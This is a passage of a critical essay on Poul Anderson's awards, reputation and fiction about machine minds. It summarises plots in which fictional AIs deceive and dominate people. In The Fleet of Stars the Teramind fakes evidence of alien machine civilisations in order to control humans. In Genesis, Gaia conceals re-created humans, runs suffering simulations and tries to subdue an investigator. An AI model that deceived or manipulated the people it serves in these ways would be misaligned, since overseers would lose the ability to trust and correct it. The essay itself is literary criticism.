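The third date, 1978, is a mistake. SF Encyclopedia gives it in its entry on Anderson, but its list of winners, *SFWA Grand Master Award*, puts him under 1998 and records no award for 1978. Anderson won the Gandalf Grand Master award for fantasy in 1978, and whoever wrote the entry presumably confused the two awards.

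### The Prometheus awards

Anderson has five works in the Prometheus Hall of Fame, which the Libertarian Futurist Society set up for older fiction about freedom. Counts of four are out of date. The society's founder, Michael Grossberg, in *Poul Anderson's novel Orion Shall Rise to be inducted*, lists them:

- *Trader to the Stars* (1985), a collection of van Rijn stories
- *The Star Fox* (1995)
- "No Truce with Kings" (2010)
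- "Sam Hall" (2020), about a technician who invents a rebel in a police state's computer records
- *Orion Shall Rise* (2025)

The Libertarian Futurist Society (2025) confirms the last of these in a press release. His seven Prometheus awards include the 1995 prize for best novel and a special award for lifetime achievement in 2001.

The society may honour a work for ideas its author did not intend. It chose "No Truce with Kings" even though Anderson had been puzzled that people took the story for a libertarian tract. *Orion Shall Rise* (1983) is a more natural choice, though not a simple one. Long after a nuclear war, four civilisations disagree about how much technology the world should have. One of them, the Northwest Union, has a minimal government and wants to revive nuclear power in order to reach space. Grossberg finds this society attractive but praises the novel for being fair to all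 four. The book was a finalist for the society's best novel award in 1984 but did not win an award from the society until 2025.

### His reputation

Other writers have praised Anderson. James Blish, whose *A Case of Conscience* had beaten Anderson's *The Enemy Stars* to the Hugo in 1959, called *Tau Zero* "the ultimate science fiction novel". Harry Turtledove and his co-editor Martin H. Greenberg included Anderson stories in three anthologies of the best science fiction of the twentieth century, one each for military, alternate-history and time-travel stories. More recently, the novelist Jo Walton called Anderson's 1996 collection *All One Universe* "just delightful", as Grossberg reports in *A "Midsummer" tribute to Poul Anderson's imagination*.

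Anthologies are a useful check on the prizes, because editors can reprint stories that voters passed over. "Call Me Joe" (1957), in which a disabled man controls an artificial body on Jupiter with his mind, won no prizes, but the Locus database lists it in a dozen anthologies, more than any of Anderson's Hugo winners.

Some of the praise is more restrained. *Celebrating Five Favourite Works by Poul Anderson* (2019), an appreciation for his birthday, describes his dozens of novels and hundreds of shorter pieces as never less than competent and sometimes better. Keeping up that standard for half a century is a real achievement, but new readers may have to get through many competent books before they find the best ones.

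SF Encyclopedia describes Anderson as still a less clearly defined figure than Isaac Asimov or Frank Herbert, though it considers them no more skilful. It attributes this mainly to his interlocking series, which publishers issued with so little plan that readers had trouble finding out which books belonged together. This is plausible, but the quantity of his work can't be the whole reason, since Asimov published far more. Asimov had *Foundation* and the robot stories and Herbert had *Dune*, but there is no one book of Anderson's that everyone agrees on. SF Encyclopedia calls *Brain Wave* perhaps his most famous novel, Anderson himself put *Tau Zero* first, and many fantasy readers would choose *The Broken Sword*.

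His influence also reaches many people who have never read *Three Hearts and Three Lions*. The novel is credited as a source for parts of the game Dungeons & Dragons, including its paladins, its conflict between Law and Chaos, and its regenerating trolls, as Del Arroz (2026) notes in *Humble Bundle Sells 42 Poul Anderson Books for $20*.

### Reissues and the centenary

Publishers have since made the books easier to find. Baen collected the van Rijn and Flandry stories in omnibus volumes, including *Young Flandry* in 2009, and brought out the Psychotechnic League in three volumes in 2017 and 2018. NESFA Press, run by a Boston fan group, published seven large volumes of his shorter work between 2009 and 2017. These put much of his best work back in print, but SF Encyclopedia criticises the editor, Rick Katze, for arranging them by taste rather than by date, theme or series, so they do little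 to clear up the confusion.

Anderson would have turned 100 on 25 November 2026. His centenary seems to have attracted only modest notice, most visibly through a sale. Humble Bundle and the publisher Open Road Media offered 42 of his ebooks for $20 as "100 Years of Poul Anderson", with purchases supporting SFWA. The bundle included *Tau Zero*, *Brain Wave*, *The Broken Sword* and *Genesis*. Announcing the sale, Del Arroz remarked that younger readers know Anderson's name far less well than Robert Heinlein's, although both are Grand Masters.

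## What did he say about machine minds?

Anderson wrote about machine minds from about 1950 until the year before he died, but nearly always in fiction. His direct remarks on the subject are few and short, and his stories don't all support the same view.

### The earlier stories

In "Quixote and the Windmill" (1950), one of the first Psychotechnic League stories, two unemployed drunks wrongly fear that self-aware robots will replace humanity, and they meet a robot that is also out of work.

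"Kings Who Die", published in the magazine *If* in March 1962, features a human brain joined to a computer. This is now called intelligence amplification, because the computer raises a person's own abilities instead of thinking as a separate mind. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who expanded the idea behind *Brain Wave*, cited the story twice.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that nobody could see beyond that point. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building a machine mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain. The essay cites Anderson's "Kings Who Die" as an example of science fiction's old dream of connecting brains directly to computers. In a later conference talk,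 Vinge (2005) called it the earliest story he knew of about amplifying intelligence this way. Somebody may have written an earlier one, but Vinge knew the field as a writer, having published "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, in 1966.

"Goat Song" (1972) retells the myth of Orpheus with a computer as the ruler. The machine, called SUM, runs a near-utopia and orders everyone's life, except in a wild country where no laws apply. It also records people's personalities and promises to resurrect the dead in new bodies, but only in some distant future. According to Black Gate's *Golden Age of Science Fiction*, a singer persuades SUM's human spokeswoman to let him plead for the return of his dead lover. SUM agrees, provided he doesn't look back on the way out to see whether she is following. He looks, and SUM immediately puts her back in its memory banks. He then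 preaches revolution against the machine until the women of a primitive cult kill him.

In *Going for Infinity*, a late collection with autobiographical notes, Anderson told the history of the idea behind his story "Goat Song", in which a giant computer keeps dead people as data. Harlan Ellison had used the same idea in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which he began at a writers' conference in 1966. The two stories had little else in common, but Anderson asked Ellison's permission anyway. He thought the idea was "pretty new at the time". A reader's essay, *Goat Song, by Poul Anderson*, points out that Arthur C. Clarke and Jack Vance had both used it in novels of 1956. The first magazine to buy "Goat Song" folded, so the story waited about five years for publication.

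The same essay calls the story a libertarian parable about a tyranny that people have imposed on themselves by handing everything over to SUM. That reading fits the ending, although SUM keeps the bargain and the singer breaks it. The story is weak evidence of what Anderson personally feared. Black Gate's reviewer had been tremendously impressed by it when young, but found on rereading that it had lost some of its force, partly because a computer controlling civilisation was such a common device at the time.

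A few years later Anderson gave Poole and Scott nearly the opposite picture. He said the computers that let one person do a corporation's work in the Technic History had "paradoxically reinforced individualism". The difference is that van Rijn's computers follow his orders, while SUM follows nobody's.

But the Technic History also has faster-than-light ships and an open frontier. Later in the interview he said that unless someone invented an interstellar drive, people would have to start finding "the frontiers within ourselves". In the 1990s he wrote a series in which nobody can travel faster than light and the computers become more intelligent than their owners.

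### The two Anson Guthries

The series began in 1993 with *Harvest of Stars* and continued with *The Stars Are Also Fire* the next year and *Harvest the Fire* the year after that. The fourth and last novel, *The Fleet of Stars*, came out in 1997. Anderson hadn't planned four books, but he told *Locus* that while writing the first, he saw that he had barely touched on some of its implications.

The central character is Anson Guthrie, founder of Fireball, the company that dominates space. Guthrie died long ago, but a computer copy of his personality, which Anderson called a "download", still runs the business. The Avantists, a movement that rules North America as a police state, capture a second copy, which Fireball had made to accompany a probe to a planet of Alpha Centauri. They reprogram it by force and use it to send Fireball false orders. A pilot named Kyra Davis and other loyalists race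 to stop them, and Guthrie eventually leads his followers away to colonise the planet.

It is unclear whether either copy is Guthrie. Both started with his memories and character, so before the reprogramming they had equal claims. But if Guthrie is one person, they can't both be him, since they are fighting each other. Perhaps neither is, and the man died. Or perhaps a person is a pattern that can run in several places at once. In that case the Avantists have found the weakness in this kind of immortality, because anyone who can copy the pattern can also edit it. Guthrie's loyal employees have a more practical problem, because they know him only through a machine, and a second machine can give orders in the same voice.

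Anderson spoke to Locus of copying "at least the basic aspects" of a personality, so the copy may lack something. According to *Poul Anderson's Future Histories* (2012), a reader's survey of his invented chronologies, some uploads in the series travel to other stars and preside over newly planted ecologies there, while others go into newly grown human bodies.

Reviewers were lukewarm about the first book, *Harvest of Stars*. Publishers Weekly found the plot flat and complained about "trite, intrusive lectures on liberty". The American Spectator's *Harvesting Assumptions and Stars* gave it a B+. Its reviewer loved the descriptions of starlight but thought that Anderson described the civil war too dispassionately, or only after it had happened.

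Readers on both the left and the right could find something to dislike in the politics. SF Encyclopedia finds an "oddly resentful" disenchantment in the series and objects that Anderson blames environmentalists for the state of an Earth ruined by centuries of exploitation. The American Spectator, a conservative magazine, thought a passage on ecology sounded like Al Gore. It also criticized the novel for treating evolution as settled, a weak objection to hard science fiction. SF Encyclopedia still calls the escape from Earth "sustained and exhilarating" and considers the four books a deliberate summation of his career.

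### Peaceful rule and a false discovery

By the last book, *The Fleet of Stars*, the machines govern. Kirkus Reviews (1997) describes Earth, the Moon and Mars as benevolently ruled by the cybercosm, an aggregate of machine intelligences, and by the Teramind, its highest form. Publishers Weekly calls this rule a "benign despotism".

A magazine review of the first novel, also titled *Harvest of Stars*, explains why Anderson objected to such a future. Computers take over intellectual work as earlier machines took over physical work. Jobs become scarce and mostly meaningless, planners regulate life from birth to death, and only people willing to become half machine have any real role. The reviewer adds that humanity survives and learns to manage the planet, so this isn't a prophecy of doom. Anderson seems to accept that most people would be content in that world and that few share his taste for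 wilderness and challenge.

Anderson once told Poole and Scott he had noticed that dedicated communists sincerely thought of themselves as free, because they wanted to do what they were allowed to do. So perhaps, he said, freedom is "being in a cage which reaches further than you want to fly". By that standard, most people under the cybercosm are free, and the few who want to leave are not. A weakness of this definition is that a ruler can also satisfy it by making people want less.

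The Teramind tries something close to that in *The Fleet of Stars*. The sun's gravity bends passing light and focuses it far beyond the planets, so instruments placed out there can use the sun as an enormous telescope. Colonists in a distant system hear that the Teramind has discovered something spectacular this way and suppressed the discovery. It has also sabotaged an attempt by settlers on the asteroid Proserpina to build a similar instrument. An upload of Guthrie travels to the solar system to investigate.

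Fenn, a young former policeman, raids a station on Mars that receives the data, and finds what look like signs of distant, ancient machine civilisations. Guthrie doesn't believe it. He organises his own raid on the lens's focus and learns that no such civilisations exist. The Teramind had planned the deception to control the humans in its charge, presumably because people who thought machines had inherited the rest of the universe would expect the same to happen to them.

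The plot makes a good case against trusting a kindly ruler whom nobody can check. It also makes Anderson's task easier, because a Teramind that governed just as well and told the truth would have been much harder for Guthrie to argue with.

Kirkus Reviews called the novel "flabby and meandering" and the whole series very disappointing. Publishers Weekly was kinder and said that Anderson's many admirers would find it an exciting finish. It added that most readers would have decided long ago what they thought of his dialogue, descriptions and "libertarian political agenda".

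### Genesis

In *Genesis* (2000), machines have displaced humanity and disagree about whether to bring it back. The early chapters follow two people who join the machines by choice. According to Publishers Weekly (2000), the astronaut Christian Brannock has his personality uploaded so that he can go on exploring, and two centuries later Laurinda Ashcroft, a human link to the supercomputer Terra Central, chooses to merge with it. Terra Central eventually becomes part of Gaia, the mind that governs Earth. Under Gaia, according to Kirkus Reviews (2000), people can't make war even if they want to.

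Humanity dies out. Copies of Brannock and other machine intelligences spread through the galaxy at less than the speed of light and multiply wherever they arrive. Together they begin to form a galactic brain. Its units, called nodes, keep their own consciousness and can divide into several minds and merge again.

About a billion years from now, the swelling sun threatens Earth, and Gaia wants to let the planet burn. The other nodes find this perverse and suspect that she is hiding something, so a node called Alpha sends a lesser mind, Wayfarer, to investigate. Wayfarer contains a little of Brannock and makes two new versions of him. One explores Earth's surface in a robot body. The other, a simulated man called Christian, meets a simulated Laurinda inside Gaia, and they fall in love.

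Christian and Laurinda visit what Anderson calls emulations, simulated histories with conscious inhabitants. Gaia has been running these alternate pasts and futures, and untold numbers of people have suffered in them. Meanwhile, the robot Brannock learns that she has secretly re-created living humans on the real Earth, and she tries to subdue him. According to *Poul Anderson's Future Histories*, she hopes the emulations will teach her how to guide the new humans, to whom she appears as their gods, towards a stable, free technological society. The other minds may well object to the return of conflict and suffering. The novel ends with Gaia waiting for "the judgment from the stars".

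There are now so many Brannocks that it hardly makes sense to ask which is the real one. *GENESIS* (2017), a set of reader's notes, describes how the local intelligence on one distant planet absorbs a copy of him that no longer wants to be a separate being. In *GMRC Review*, McCarn asks whether that counts as a death, given that the program continues to exist, and whether shutting down an emulated person would be murder. Anderson doesn't answer either question. The copy's consent matters to whether anyone wronged it, but not to whether anyone survived, since people can also consent to dying.

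*Poul Anderson's Future Histories* raises a more basic objection, that Anderson never shows how the emulations could be conscious. It argues that a program applies rules to symbols without understanding them, and that a map of a brain is not a brain. It finds the artificial neural systems in the Harvest of Stars books more convincing because they would do what a brain does. If the objection is right, nobody suffers in the emulations, and Gaia has done much less harm than the plot requires. But the objection assumes the point in dispute. Vinge's 1993 essay cites John Searle and Roger Penrose as arguing against machine minds, but also describes a 1992 workshop where participants generally agreed that minds can exist outside living tissue.

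If the inhabitants are conscious, Gaia is like a benevolent God who permits suffering, which is how McCarn reads her. The novel's defence of that suffering is that people need some struggle to make progress and some freedom to keep them from despair. This is a better argument for leaving people alone than for creating them to watch them struggle, and the emulated people never agreed to take part.

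The machines already explore, think and create on a scale that people could never match, so nobody needs the new humans for their work. Gaia seems to want them for what they might become if somebody guides them without controlling them completely. Publishers Weekly found a warmer purpose for them in the love story, and read the whole book as praise of human love and the thirst for knowledge.

Publishers Weekly also called *Genesis* "brilliantly conceived" and thought Anderson had blended its episodes into a single moving work. Most of the other reviewers did not think the episodes fit together. Kirkus Reviews saw "vivid vignettes but no discernible whole", and McCarn enjoyed the ideas but gave the book three out of five because so many characters appear once and vanish. The novel is disjointed because more than half of it, according to Carey's review of *Genesis*, is a story Anderson had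 already published in Gregory Benford's anthology *Far Futures*. Carey thought the new material had an air of "rehashing old territory". SF Encyclopedia, more favourably, calls the result elegiac and concise.

The writer Damien Broderick (2000), reviewing the novel for *The New York Review of Science Fiction*, thought the main problem was its subject, because if intelligence keeps improving itself, the far future will be incomprehensible, and an author can't show us minds that are beyond us. Anderson tried to solve this by telling the story as a myth. The narrator keeps reminding us that beings like Alpha and Wayfarer had no names and did not hold conversations. Broderick admired the attempt but suspected that it failed, partly because readers who are told so often that the characters are constructs may stop caring about them.

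This difficulty is also a reason to be careful about inferring Anderson's beliefs from his plots. A novel set a billion years from now needs somebody human in it, and uploads let him bring a man and a woman from near our own time into the story. He would have found uploads useful whether or not he thought anyone could make one.

### What he said outside the fiction

In his 1997 interview with Locus, Anderson called it "perfectly obvious" that two revolutions were under way, in cybernetics and biology. He was less definite about uploading. He said that one notion in *Harvest of Stars* was that it "will become possible" to copy a personality, and that the idea was "not original with me of course". This was the premise of a novel, and he had also used time travel as a premise without believing in it.

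His views on rapid change are clearer. He told Poole and Scott that radical changes happen, as when hunters became farmers, but that people need time to assimilate them and develop institutions to handle them. Although he was talking about politics rather than computers, this view and his distrust of large systems suggest that his dislike of the cybercosm was more than a plot device.

In the Locus excerpts and the *Reason* interview, Anderson does not say whether he thinks machines are likely to become conscious, or whether conscious machines would be dangerous. He may have done so elsewhere, since he wrote many forewords and essays. The nearest thing to an opinion on this comes from *The Infinite Voyage* (1969), his non-fiction book about space travel. According to one reader's summary, he argued there that humans must explore space themselves because machines cannot cope with the unforeseen.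 Thirty years later, in *Genesis*, he had machines explore the galaxy without humans. He may have changed his mind about what machines could do, or he may just have wanted to try out a different assumption.
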